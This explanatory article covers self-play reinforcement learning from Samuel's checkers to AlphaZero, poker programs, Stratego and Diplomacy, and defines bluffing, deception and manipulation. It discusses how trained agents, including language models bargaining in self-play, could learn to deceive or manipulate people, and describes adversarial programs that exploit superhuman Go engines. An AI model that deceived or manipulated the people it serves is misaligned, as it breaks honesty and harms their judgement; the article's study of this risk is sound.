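# Self-play learning in social settings and the risk of learned manipulation

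## Self-play, social games and what counts as manipulation

Self-play trains a computer program to make decisions by having it play a game against copies of itself. It is a form of reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the results of its own actions instead of from worked examples. Researchers first tried self-play on checkers in the 1950s, and by 2017 it had produced programs that beat the strongest existing players of chess and Go without learning from human games. Researchers have since applied it to games of bargaining, secret roles and conversation, where playing well depends on what the other players believe. Machine learning, game theory and philosophy all bear on whether a system trained this way could learn to deceive or manipulate people, but the three fields sometimes use different words for the same things.

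### How self-play works

An agent is a program that, at each step, observes its situation, picks an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how good the outcome was. The rule it uses to pick actions is called its policy. Today the policy is usually a neural network, a very large formula whose adjustable numbers, the weights, determine its output for a given input. Training changes the weights so that actions that led to higher reward become more likely. Formally, the agent maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, the sum of its rewards over time, where a factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. In most board games the only reward comes at the end, so the training procedure has to determine which of the many moves led to it. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) lists this problem of assigning credit among the reasons reinforcement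 learning had seen few practical successes until then.

A game also needs an opponent. People play slowly, and a hand-coded opponent never improves. In self-play, the agent plays against its current version or an earlier one. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) includes both in its definition of the term.

AlphaZero, a program from the laboratory DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), shows one full cycle. As Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe it, the network starts with random weights. Given a position, it puts out a probability p for each move and a forecast v of the final result. The program plays a whole game, choosing the moves of both sides. Before each move it searches ahead, playing out many continuations in simulation with the network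 as its guide, and arrives at a better set of move probabilities, π. When the game ends, the rules fix a score z: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win. The program then adjusts the weights θ to shrink the quantity

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the network predicted the wrong result. The second is large when the network's first guess at a move differs from what the search settled on. The third, scaled by a constant c, keeps the weights from growing too large. The adjusted network plays the next games, and the cycle repeats.

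This loop has no teacher. The search improves on the network's guess, the network learns to guess what the search would have found, and the next search starts from a better guess. Playing against a copy also helps because the copy is exactly as strong as the learner. A beginner loses to a master whatever it tries, so it learns very little from the results, whereas between equals a small improvement changes who wins. The advantage doesn't last long. Ilya Sutskever, then research director of OpenAI, explained in Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) that whatever you discover, "your opponent immediately uses it against you".

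### From checkers to AlphaZero

*Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, published in 1959 by the IBM engineer Arthur Samuel, describes a program that played against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its way of scoring positions after every move, while Beta kept the same scoring for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's scoring. If Alpha lost too often (three times was the usual limit), the program drastically changed Alpha's scoring to get it out of a dead end. Samuel wrote by hand the 38 measurable features of a position that the scoring could use, and the program used 16 of them at a time. The program also played people, and in separate experiments it followed recorded games from checkers books.

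Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, built a backgammon program, TD-Gammon, in which a single network, rather than two separate players, chose the moves for both sides. The network began with random weights and played dreadfully at first, with some games lasting several thousand moves, where people need 50 or 60. After 200,000 games, a network given only the raw board position played at a strong intermediate level. Later versions, which added hand-made features, came close to the best human players, and former world champion Bill Robertie beat version 2.1 by one point in a 40-game session. After TD-Gammon's analysis went against an opening play that experts had favoured for some thirty years, they gave it up.

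Tesauro warned that self-play might fail in games without chance. Dice push a backgammon player into many different positions. Without them, two copies of the same player might keep to a narrow set of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that happens to hold up against itself. He noted that researchers had already seen such failures in checkers and Go.

DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, first learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved through self-play. A year later, AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, reports that it started from random play and, after about three days and 4.9 million games against itself, won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. The researchers also trained a second network of the same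 design only to predict expert moves. That network was better at predicting them and at first played better too, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours. The self-taught program ended up playing better but less like a person, which was no disadvantage in Go.

AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess), starting with only the rules. It played 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, winning 28 and drawing the rest. Scientific American reported that it won 155 games and lost six in a later 1,000-game match. The two DeepMind programs differ slightly in which copy of themselves they play. AlphaGo Zero generated its games with the best version so far and replaced it only when a newer one won by a margin of 55%, while AlphaZero always played its latest version.

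### What makes a game social

Chess and Go have two players who see the whole board, want opposite things and have no need to speak. Games that meet fewer of these conditions are more social.

As games become more social, full information is usually the first feature to disappear. In poker, players cannot see each other's cards, so they infer them from behaviour, which can mislead. Programs that learned by self-play have mastered poker too. With more than two players, alliances become possible, and a strong position may be worth little if the others combine against the player who holds it. Players' interests may partly overlap, like those of a buyer and a seller who both want a deal but not at the same price. Players may also talk. Game theorists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that bind nobody and don't directly affect the players' payoffs. Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players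 negotiate alliances and then write their orders in secret, has all of these features. So do many hidden-role games, such as Werewolf, in which some players secretly work against the rest.

Game theory supplies exact terms for the part about interests. A player's best response is the strategy that earns most against given strategies of the others. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which everyone is already playing a best response, so that nobody gains by changing only their own. In a zero-sum game the players' gains and losses always add up to zero, as in chess, where one side's +1 is the other's −1. In a mixed-motive game interests partly agree and partly conflict. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two suspects must each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to confess. With the sentences that Zhang and colleagues use, counted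 as negative payoffs in years, it looks like this:

| | B denies | B confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **A denies** | A −2, B −2 | A −8, B −1 |
| **A confesses** | A −1, B −8 | A −7, B −7 |

Confessing shortens A's sentence whatever B does, from two years to one if B denies and from eight to seven if B confesses. The same holds for B, so the only equilibrium is for both to confess and serve seven years, although both would prefer the two years they would serve if both denied. In self-play, two copies that are each rewarded only according to their own sentence will drift towards confession for the same reason. Self-play does not steer them towards the outcome both would prefer unless the designer builds that into the reward.

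The table also shows that, whatever A does, A serves six fewer years if B denies. An agent in A's place that could speak to B first would therefore benefit from any message, true or false, that made B more likely to deny.

### Bluffs, lies, deception, persuasion and manipulation

A bluff is a misleading move that the rules allow and that opponents know to expect, such as a large bet on a weak hand. Whether opponents expect the move matters as much as whether the rules allow it. *The Moral Poker Face*, an essay on the ethics of bluffing, rejects an argument that bluffing is as acceptable in daily life as it is in poker, partly because people in everyday dealings do not know that bluffing is part of the game.

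The economist Joel Sobel's *Lying and Deception in Games* (2019) defines a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false. The definition requires words with an accepted meaning, but deliberately leaves out the speaker's aim and the listener's reaction. By this definition, a woman selling a house lies if she says her lowest price is $90,000 when she would accept $80,000. *Second Thoughts About Bluffing* (2015), the source of these figures, argues that misstating a bargaining position in this way is typically not lying. The case is hard to classify because many buyers half expect such a misstatement, which puts it somewhere between a bluff in poker and an ordinary false statement.

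Deception is behaviour that produces a false belief in another agent because the false belief serves the deceiver's goal. It does not require a lie. A seller deceives a buyer if she truthfully mentions that another couple viewed the house on Saturday but leaves out that they have since bought elsewhere. A lie that nobody believes is not deception, because it produces no false belief. In Sobel's formal definition, a message is deceptive if it leaves the listener with beliefs further from the truth than another available message would have.

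That version has a consequence that is easy to miss: deception can survive between players who understand each other's strategies perfectly. A poker player may know exactly how often an opponent bluffs and still not know whether this particular bet is a bluff. Sobel finds that deception of this kind is typical of zero-sum games in which one side holds private information and its equilibrium strategy is partly random. (He also uses "bluff" more widely, for any deception that benefits the sender.)

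Persuasion means changing someone's beliefs or choices through communication, honest or not. A seller who shows a buyer what neighbouring houses sold for last year is persuading, and there is nothing wrong with that.

Manipulation is the hardest of these terms to define. *The Ethics of Manipulation*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018, revised March 2026), uses the example of Irving, who wants Tonya to change her plans and has run out of reasons to give her. He might make her feel guilty, nag her, or lead her to doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his. Philosophers usually distinguish such tactics from both rational persuasion and coercion, but they have not agreed on what the tactics have in common. Some define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, others as trickery, and others as pressure. Each definition has trouble with some cases. For example,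 defining manipulation as hidden influence excludes nagging, which its target can hardly fail to notice.

For studying trained systems, a workable definition of manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement, to ends they would not endorse. This definition covers trickery well but open pressure less well, because nagging counts only where it wears judgement down. The condition about ends excludes bluffing in poker. A player who folds to a bluff loses money, but they chose to play knowing that others would try to bluff. An agent that bluffs well at poker has therefore learned to deceive, in Sobel's sense, without manipulating anyone.

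Calling a machine deceptive need not be a claim about its inner life. Sobel's definition refers to messages, beliefs and the alternatives open to the sender, all of which an outsider can in principle check. The "because" in the definition of deception can refer to training, in which false beliefs in other players led to reward and the reward made the behaviour that caused those beliefs more common. Biologists' examples have the same structure. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, a forum essay, discusses a predator that copies its prey's mating signal, which works whether or not the predator understands what it is doing. The essay also discusses whether the signal still deceives once the prey expects it from both mates and predators. Under Sobel's definition it can, because the prey would be better informed if the predator signalled differently.

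*ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) shows deception arising purely from calculation. In one of its settings, a repeated ultimatum game, a sender proposes how to split some money and a receiver accepts or leaves both with nothing. The agents only maximise expected reward, but those with deeper models of what the other side believes choose actions partly to shape those beliefs, and they exploit partners with shallower models. The researchers built in the belief models, so the study is not evidence that self-play alone would produce the same skill. It does show that machine deception can be explained without consciousness. Plain error falls outside the definition. A chatbot that gives the wrong date for a battle creates a false belief, but normally nothing in its training rewarded that belief.

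### Whom the agent trained against, and what human data went in

What anyone can conclude from a training experiment depends largely on two facts. The first is whom the agent trained against: itself, a frozen model, a model of humans, or real people. A frozen model no longer learns. Researchers often report training against one, called fixed-opponent training, alongside self-play, although the two are different. Samuel's Beta stayed fixed only during a game and then caught up with Alpha. A frozen opponent never catches up, so an agent that beats it may have found only that opponent's particular weakness. Training against real people is the expensive option. The robotics researcher Chelsea Finn pointed out to Quanta Magazine that the famous successes all came from settings that a computer can simulate perfectly. A program can reproduce the rules of chess exactly but not a human listener, so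 an agent that practises persuasion on a copy of itself is using an imperfect substitute for a person.

The other fact is what human data the agent was trained on: none, human play to imitate, or human text for pretraining. An agent trained from scratch starts from random weights and sees no human examples. Hand-made features are an in-between case, since they contain human knowledge of the game but no record of how people play it.

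| System | Trained against | Human data |
|---|---|---|
| Samuel's checkers program | Itself; also real people | Recorded games in some experiments; hand-made features |
| TD-Gammon, bare-board version | Itself | None |
| TD-Gammon, later versions | Itself | No human games, but hand-made features |
| AlphaGo | Itself, after a first stage of imitation | Imitation of expert moves |
| AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero | Itself | None |
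| A language model in self-play | Itself | Pretraining on human text |

The last row needs the most care because a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of human writing. A researcher might then set two copies to bargain with each other. This second stage may use no new human examples, but a pretrained language model still hasn't learned "without human data" in the sense that AlphaGo Zero did. It is closer to the original AlphaGo, which learned from human play before improving through self-play.

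Starting from a trained language model instead of random weights matters more in conversation than it did in Go, because a sentence works only if the listener shares the language, while a winning move wins under the rules even if nobody understands it. Two networks with random weights would have no English to bargain in. Copies of a language model already have English, so they can talk to people immediately, and they also have whatever their training text contained about haggling, flattery, sales talk and fraud. A dishonest tactic that appears after self-play may therefore have come from that text, with the reward only making it more frequent. To tell how much self-play added, researchers have to test the same model before self-play begins.

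## Why self-play succeeds in two-player zero-sum games and learns to bluff

Self-play has had its clearest successes in games between two players whose interests are exactly opposed, because some forms of self-play provably approach an equilibrium in these games. An equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average if the rules favour neither side. When the game has hidden cards or pieces, an equilibrium strategy usually has to include bluffing, so a program can learn to bluff from the rules and the score alone.

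### The minimax guarantee

Let u(x, y) be the first player's average payoff when the first player uses strategy x and the second uses strategy y. Because the game is zero-sum, the second player's payoff is −u(x, y). Suppose x* and y* form an equilibrium that gives the first player v. Since y* is a best response to x*, the second player cannot earn more by switching to another strategy. Any such switch therefore leaves the first player with at least as much as before:

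u(x*, y) ≥ v for every strategy y

The same argument with the players swapped shows that y* holds the first player to at most v. John von Neumann proved in his 1928 minimax theorem that every finite game of this kind has such a value v, as long as players may choose their moves at random.

If the game favours neither side, or the players take turns in the better seat, the value averages out at zero. Brown and Sandholm (2019) state in *Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Poker* that an equilibrium player does not lose on average, no matter what the opponent does. The player can still lose a particular hand or match, and is not guaranteed to win on average. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time, and someone who does so breaks even against everyone, including an opponent who always plays rock. In poker, opponents make mistakes that cost them money, so an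 equilibrium player profits without studying those opponents.

This is why a program that will later face people can train well enough against a copy of itself. Once it has found an equilibrium, it needs no information about their habits. It might win more by exploiting those habits, but it would have to leave the equilibrium to do so, and an alert opponent could then exploit the program.

### Regret matching

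AlphaZero's search works on positions that both players can see. Poker programs have mostly used another kind of self-play, which grew out of regret matching. The economists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell introduced that procedure in 2000. *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) explains regret matching with rock-paper-scissors played for a dollar a round.

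Suppose you play rock, your opponent plays paper, and you lose a dollar. Paper would have drawn, which is one dollar better, and scissors would have won, which is two dollars better. Those differences are your regrets: 0 for rock, 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. In general, if you played aₜ in round t and your opponent played bₜ, your total regret for an action a after T rounds is

R(a) = Σₜ [u(a, bₜ) − u(aₜ, bₜ)]

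In the next round you choose each action with a probability proportional to its regret, counting negative regrets as zero:

p(a) = max(R(a), 0) / Σ max(R(a′), 0)

where the sum in the second line runs over all the actions a′. If no regret is positive, you choose among all actions with equal probability. In the example, you now play rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0, 1/3 and 2/3. Say you play scissors and lose to rock. This round adds regrets of 1, 2 and 0, the totals become 1, 3 and 2, and the next probabilities are 1/6, 3/6 and 2/6.

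An opponent who knew you were using this rule could predict which actions you favor and beat you. But in self-play both sides use it, and in a two-player zero-sum game their average strategies over all rounds converge to an equilibrium, though their strategies in individual rounds may keep fluctuating.

Each player's average regret shrinks towards zero as the rounds go by. When it is at most ε per round for both, neither player could have earned more than ε extra per round by sticking to any one action. Adding these two bounds cancels the players' average winnings, because one player's winnings are the other's losses. The players' possible gains from abandoning their average strategies therefore total at most 2ε per round. As ε goes to zero, so does any reason to deviate, and the average strategies approach an equilibrium. In a game that is not zero-sum, the winnings do not cancel and this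 proof fails.

Poker involves a series of decisions, so poker programs use an extension called counterfactual regret minimization, which tracks regret separately at each decision point. Because the program has both players' strategies, it can calculate after each simulated hand how much better or worse it would have done with each action it did not take.

### Bluffing with three cards

The mathematician Harold Kuhn devised a tiny version of poker that people can solve by hand, and researchers have recently used it to train language models. The deck has three cards: a king, a queen and a jack. Two players each put one chip in the pot and receive one card, and the third card stays face down. The first player either checks (passes) or bets one chip. If the first player checks, the second may check or bet. A player facing a bet either calls, by matching it, or folds and gives up the pot. If nobody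 folds, the higher card wins.

A player should never fold a king or call with a jack. The choice is harder when the first player has checked and the second holds the jack. The jack always loses when the players compare cards, so the second player can win the pot only if they bet and the first player folds.

Suppose the second player bets with every king and with a fraction b of jacks. A first player who holds the queen and faces a bet knows that the other card is the king or the jack, and that the two were equally likely at the deal. The chance that the bet is a bluff is therefore b/(1 + b). Calling wins three chips if it is a bluff and costs one more if it is not, so calling and folding are equally good when

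3 · b/(1 + b) = 1/(1 + b)

which gives b = 1/3. The second player should bluff with one jack in three. The holder of a queen then faces a bluff in one bet out of four, and cannot profit from knowing it.

To see what happens at other rates, let c be how often the first player calls with a queen and k how often the first player opens by betting a king. Suppose also that the second player, when facing a bet with a queen, calls one time in three, which is the equilibrium rate. A formula in mathproblems.info's *Problem 203 Answer* then reduces to this average result for the first player, in chips per hand:

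(1/6) · [−b + c(3b − 1) + k(1/3 − b)]

At b = 1/3, both inner brackets are zero, so the first player loses 1/18 of a chip per hand regardless of c and k. At any other rate, one of the brackets is positive and the first player can exploit it.

| Second player's bluffs with a jack | First player's best reply | First player's average per hand |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Fold every queen to a bet; open by betting every king | +1/18 |
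| One time in six | The same | 0 |
| One time in three | No reply does better than another | −1/18 |
| Half the time | Call with every queen; check every king | 0 |
| Always | The same | +1/6 |

The first player's loss of 1/18 comes from acting first, and it averages out if the players swap seats after each hand. The first player can also bluff. In equilibrium, they can open by betting a jack at any rate from zero to one in three, but they must then bet kings three times as often and adjust how often they call accordingly.

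Self-play arrives at these numbers through reward alone. If the second player never bluffs, the first player does best by folding every queen to a bet. But then the second player can profit by betting with a jack after a check. Compared with checking, this bet gains two chips at least half the time and loses one extra chip the rest of the time. Regret for not bluffing builds up, and bluffs become more common. If they become too common, the first player does better by calling with queens, so each bluff loses an extra chip and the bluffing rate falls again, with the average settling at one in three.

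The program can learn to bluff without seeing a person do it and without a theory of what other players are like. The agents that Alon and colleagues studied came with built-in models of their partners' beliefs, whereas regret matching starts with only the rules and the payoffs. *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* shows that bluffing requires only a reward for winning the pot and a hidden card, which makes a bet with a jack look like a bet with a king. Kuhn noted in the paper that people generally thought of bluffing as a psychological matter that put poker out of reach of mathematics.

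### Libratus and Pluribus

Full-sized poker is much harder to compute. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, too many for any computer to visit even once. *Superhuman AI for Heads-Up No-Limit Poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) describes three ways that Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, coped with this. Before the match, it played a simplified game against itself, using a form of counterfactual regret minimization that explores only a sample of the possibilities. The simplified game allowed fewer bet sizes and grouped similar hands, reducing the 2.4 billion possible hands in the last betting round to 1.25 million groups. During a real hand, Libratus computed a more detailed strategy for the rest of that hand, designed not to give the opponent an advantage elsewhere in the game. Overnight, it computed replies to the bet sizes that its opponents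 had used most among those missing from its original strategy.

In January 2017, four professionals who specialised in this form of poker played 120,000 hands against Libratus over 20 days, competing for shares of a $200,000 prize pool. Libratus beat each of them, and its overall margin was 0.147 big blinds per hand. (The big blind is the larger of two bets players must make before seeing any shared cards.) Libratus bluffed, as any competitive poker strategy must, and it had trained only against itself, without using human games. The professionals' bets did, however, determine which gaps in its strategy it filled each night.

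In 2019, the same two researchers moved to six-player poker with Pluribus, which also learned from scratch by playing copies of itself. The main computation took eight days on one 64-core server and cost about $144 in rented computing. During play, Pluribus searched ahead assuming that each player might switch among four strategies: its own precomputed plan, and three versions of that plan that folded more, called more or raised more. Before each decision, it also calculated what it would do with every possible hand, so that its bets would not give away its cards.

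Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus in two ways. In one test, it played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, drawn from a pool of 13. It won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25. In the other, Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of Pluribus, which won an average of 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 15. Brown and Sandholm used a statistical method to remove much of the luck from both results. Both were statistically significant, but Ferguson's individual loss was not.

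The minimax guarantee does not cover six-player poker, even though the game is still zero-sum. In a two-player game, whatever one player loses goes to the other, but with six players, an opponent's mistake may benefit a third player and leave you worse off. Players who each follow a different equilibrium may also not be in equilibrium together. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a game in which each player picks a spot on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, but there are infinitely many, so players who each choose one independently will probably not end up evenly spaced.

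There is no proof that Pluribus had to win, but some of the theory still holds with more than two players. Counterfactual regret minimization still drives average regret towards zero and eliminates actions that are worse than some alternative whatever the others do. The rest of the explanation for Pluribus's success probably lies in poker itself. Players may not collude, they have no deals to negotiate, and folding often reduces a hand to a contest between two. Diplomacy, by contrast, depends on alliances, and self-play from scratch has mastered a two-player version but has had much more trouble with the full seven-player game.

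### Stratego, and where play stands in 2026

In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the other's flag. Neither player sees the rank of an enemy piece until it fights. A player's pieces can be arranged in more than 10³³ ways, whereas a hold'em player has only 1,326 possible starting hands. This is why the search methods behind Libratus do not scale to Stratego.

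DeepMind's program DeepNash plays Stratego without search. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) trained it from scratch in self-play, as described in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. Ordinary learning in games with hidden information tends to go in circles, as rock gives way to paper, paper to scissors and scissors to rock. To counter this, DeepNash's training subtracts a penalty, η · log(π(a)/π_ref(a)), from the reward for an action a, where π is the current policy, π_ref is a reference policy and η sets the penalty's strength. It also adds the same expression for the opponent's actions to the player's reward, which keeps the game zero-sum. With the penalty, learning settles at a fixed point, which becomes the new reference, and the process repeats. In simple games, the sequence of fixed points provably converges to an equilibrium, but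 Stratego is too large for anyone to check how close DeepNash came.

In April 2022 DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked Stratego games against people on the online platform Gravon, which placed it third among all ranked players. In one game it chased an opponent's strong piece with a low-ranking Scout, as though the Scout were the highest-ranking piece on the board. The opponent sent a Spy, the only movable piece that can beat the highest rank, and lost it to the Scout. DeepNash was trained without human games, although a former world champion, Vincent de Boer, had helped its developers find weaknesses in earlier versions. Perolat and colleagues caution that words like "bluffing" describe how the play looks to a human observer.

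DeepNash played at the level of a human expert but did not surpass the best players. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that has. Ataraxos also learned from scratch through self-play, using about a thirtieth as many training games as DeepNash, and its training cost a few thousand dollars. Training begins with large policy changes and a strong pull towards random play, then reduces both together, which keeps the program from cycling between strategies. Before each move in a real game, Ataraxos estimates what the opponent's hidden pieces are and simulates how the game might continue.

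Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, winning 15, drawing four and losing one. The match lasted three weeks, and Niemeijer knew the program would not adapt to him, so he had time and an incentive to look for a weakness. The match was therefore a better test than a few quick games, though one person's failure to find a weakness does not prove there is none.

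The method has since worked in faster games. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for an online strategy game with hidden information, using only wins and losses as the reward. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the agent took first place in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month trial and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Superhuman play in a two-player game with a great deal of hidden information no longer requires a large laboratory's budget, provided a computer can simulate the game quickly and accurately.

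### Odd strategies that beat superhuman Go programs

The minimax guarantee holds for an exact equilibrium. Programs for large games only approximate one, and a long run of wins against strong opponents can't be used to tell how far off they are. Programs for the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft 2 beat top players, but those players learned to beat the programs after more practice. Brown and Sandholm suggest this happened because the programs' training methods were not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

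Go provides the most thorough test. KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, learns through self-play much as AlphaZero does. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker against frozen copies of KataGo rather than through self-play. The attacker started from random weights, used no human games, and could consult KataGo's network to predict its replies. It played early, weak versions of KataGo first, then stronger ones as it began to win.

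Their first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without searching ahead. The researchers blocked that strategy and trained a second attacker, which got KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded and captured the ring before KataGo responded. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move. Training it took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

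Amateurs can beat the attacker at Go, but it beats KataGo because it has learned how to make KataGo blunder. The same attack also beat other superhuman Go programs, and human experts have learned to carry it out without a computer's help.

Amateurs can learn to defend against the ring in minutes. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways to make Go programs resist it too. In the first, which KataGo's developer had already adopted, a small share of self-play games started from hand-written positions containing such rings. The second put a KataGo network through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and KataGo then trained against that attacker. The third was a new Go program built around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the old type was at fault. Each defense worked well against the original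 attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three.

| Repair | New attack | Positions KataGo or the new program searched per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 network | KataGo gives away two stones and loses a large group | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 network | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| More hand-written positions, May 2024 network | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
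| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs did make attacks harder. The 81% in the fifth row falls to 4% when the network searches 4,096 positions per move. The 65% in the second row falls to 27% at 65,536 positions, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research institute FAR.AI. But the December 2023 network already plays at a superhuman level with 64 positions per move, so even the attacks that depend on limited search beat a player far stronger than any person.

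The vision transformer's failure suggests that the type of network did not cause the problem. Tseng and colleagues suspect that it comes from self-play itself. A program that plays only opponents who match its strength and reason as it does may never encounter the positions it misjudges. In 1995, Tesauro gave much the same warning about games without dice.

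## Why agents trained only with themselves often fail with people

In chess or poker, an opponent's mistake can't hurt a player who has prepared for perfect opposition. When two players share a reward, a mistake by either one hurts both. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with two tiny games. In both, the agent chooses a branch on the assumption that the person will play perfectly, and the person then makes a mistake. In the competitive game, the agent expects 3 points and gets 7. In the cooperative game, the agent expects the pair to earn 8 points, and they get 1.

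Two partners who both play well can also fail to coordinate if they have learned different conventions. A convention is one of several equally workable ways to coordinate, such as driving on the left or on the right, and it helps only those who share it. An agent that trains with copies of itself always has a partner who shares its conventions, so it can't learn from training which of its habits would confuse a stranger.

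### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) reduces the problem to a single choice. Two strangers each pick one of ten unlabelled levers, without talking and with only one try. If they pick the same lever, they score its points, and otherwise they score nothing. Nine levers are worth 1 point and one is worth 0.9.

An agent in self-play settles on one of the nine 1-point levers and then earns a full point every time it plays with its copy. Which lever it settles on depends on chance during training, so two agents from separate runs match about one time in nine and average 1/9 × 1 ≈ 0.11 points. The 0.9 lever is the only one that differs from all the others, so two strangers who both look for a lever they can agree on will choose it and earn 0.9 points, about eight times as much. Agents in self-play learn to avoid that lever because, with a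 partner they are sure of, it earns them a tenth of a point less.

In the lever game, every pair of matching choices is an equilibrium, because neither player gains by switching alone. If the players have learned different equilibria, their choices don't match and they earn nothing. This problem doesn't arise in two-player zero-sum games, where the minimax guarantee protects each player whichever equilibrium the other has learned.

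People often solve such problems by drawing on a shared background. For example, two friends who lose each other in New York may both head for the same landmark. An agent trained from scratch lacks this background. To find out how much its success depends on private conventions, researchers use cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs.

### DORA's success with two players

Diplomacy allows an unusually clean comparison because researchers have used one self-play method for both a two-player version and the full seven-player game. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes the program, DORA, which learned without human games. "No-press" means that players cannot negotiate before they write their orders. A player wins by holding 18 of the map's 34 supply centres. A unit can move, hold its ground or support another unit, but a support order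 has no effect unless it exactly matches what the other unit does.

A player may have up to 17 units with an average of 26 possible orders each, so a turn often allows more than 10²⁰ combinations. DORA handles this with two networks. A value network forecasts each player's score from a given position, and a proposal network suggests promising sets of orders. Each turn of a training game then runs as follows:

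1. DORA samples sets of orders for every player from the proposal network and keeps the likeliest as candidates.
2. It treats the turn as a small game in which each player picks one candidate. The value network's forecast for the resulting position serves as the payoff, and regret matching finds an approximate equilibrium σ.
3. It looks for good orders that the proposal network missed. It takes a strong candidate, picks a random spot on the map and gives new orders to the player's units around that spot. After many such variations, it adds the one that earns most against σ, provided the gain is large enough, and computes σ again.
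4. It plays orders drawn from σ, with an occasional random candidate for the sake of exploration.
5. Training pulls the proposal network towards σ, and pulls the forecast V(s) for the current position s towards

r(s) + γ Σₐ σ(a) V(f(s, a))

where r is the reward, a is a combination of all players' orders and f(s, a) is the position it leads to.

The search in step 3 matters because good orders can be extremely rare. In one position from Bakhtin and colleagues, Austria has only two sets of orders that dislodge a key French unit, and random sampling would find one of them about once in a million tries. Local variations raised the two-player agent's Elo rating (the scale used in chess) from 927 to 1,023, while completely random orders raised it only to 956.

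With two players, an exact version of this procedure provably converges to an equilibrium. DORA relies on approximations, but it beat top players of the two-player variant, in which France plays Austria. The players could practise against it freely before 26 official games. DORA won all 13 games as Austria, the easier side. Its average score across both sides was 87%, or 78% after a statistical correction for luck.

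Those games show that DORA was stronger than the best people, but not that it had found an equilibrium. Bakhtin and colleagues also trained programs solely to beat a frozen copy of DORA. The best one started from DORA's own networks and won 90.5% of its games, or 85.8% when DORA also searched for extra orders during play. As with KataGo, an opponent that trains against a frozen copy can find weaknesses that strong human players miss.

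### The same method with seven players

Bakhtin and colleagues put one copy of an agent in the seven-player game with six copies of another. Equally good players would average one seventh of the points, or 14.3%. SearchBot is an earlier program that learned from human games. The "human-started agent" in the table uses DORA's core learning method, but it began from networks trained on human games and kept drawing its candidate orders from those networks during training.

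| The lone player | The other six | Lone player's average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another run | 7.5% |
| DORA from another run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Human-started agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-started agent | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA's 11.0% shows that a method strong enough to beat top players one-on-one can earn less than an equal share among players with humanlike habits. The low score was not simply a failure to learn the game, because a lone SearchBot did far worse among six DORAs, at 1.1%. However, the six DORAs might have been better players as well as better matched to one another, so the 1.1% does not separate skill from shared conventions.

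The two DORA runs come closer to isolating the effect of conventions. They used the same method and differed only in their random starting point, yet each scored far below 14.3% when it was outnumbered by the other. Human error cannot explain this, since neither run involved human play. Most likely, the runs had found different equilibria. Two allies who attack a third player have to agree on where to strike, which unit moves and which one supports it. Several plans may work equally well, but the attack fails if the allies follow different ones, just as players fail when they choose different levers. Seven-player Diplomacy is zero-sum overall, but conventions still matter because players can share an interest for a few turns.

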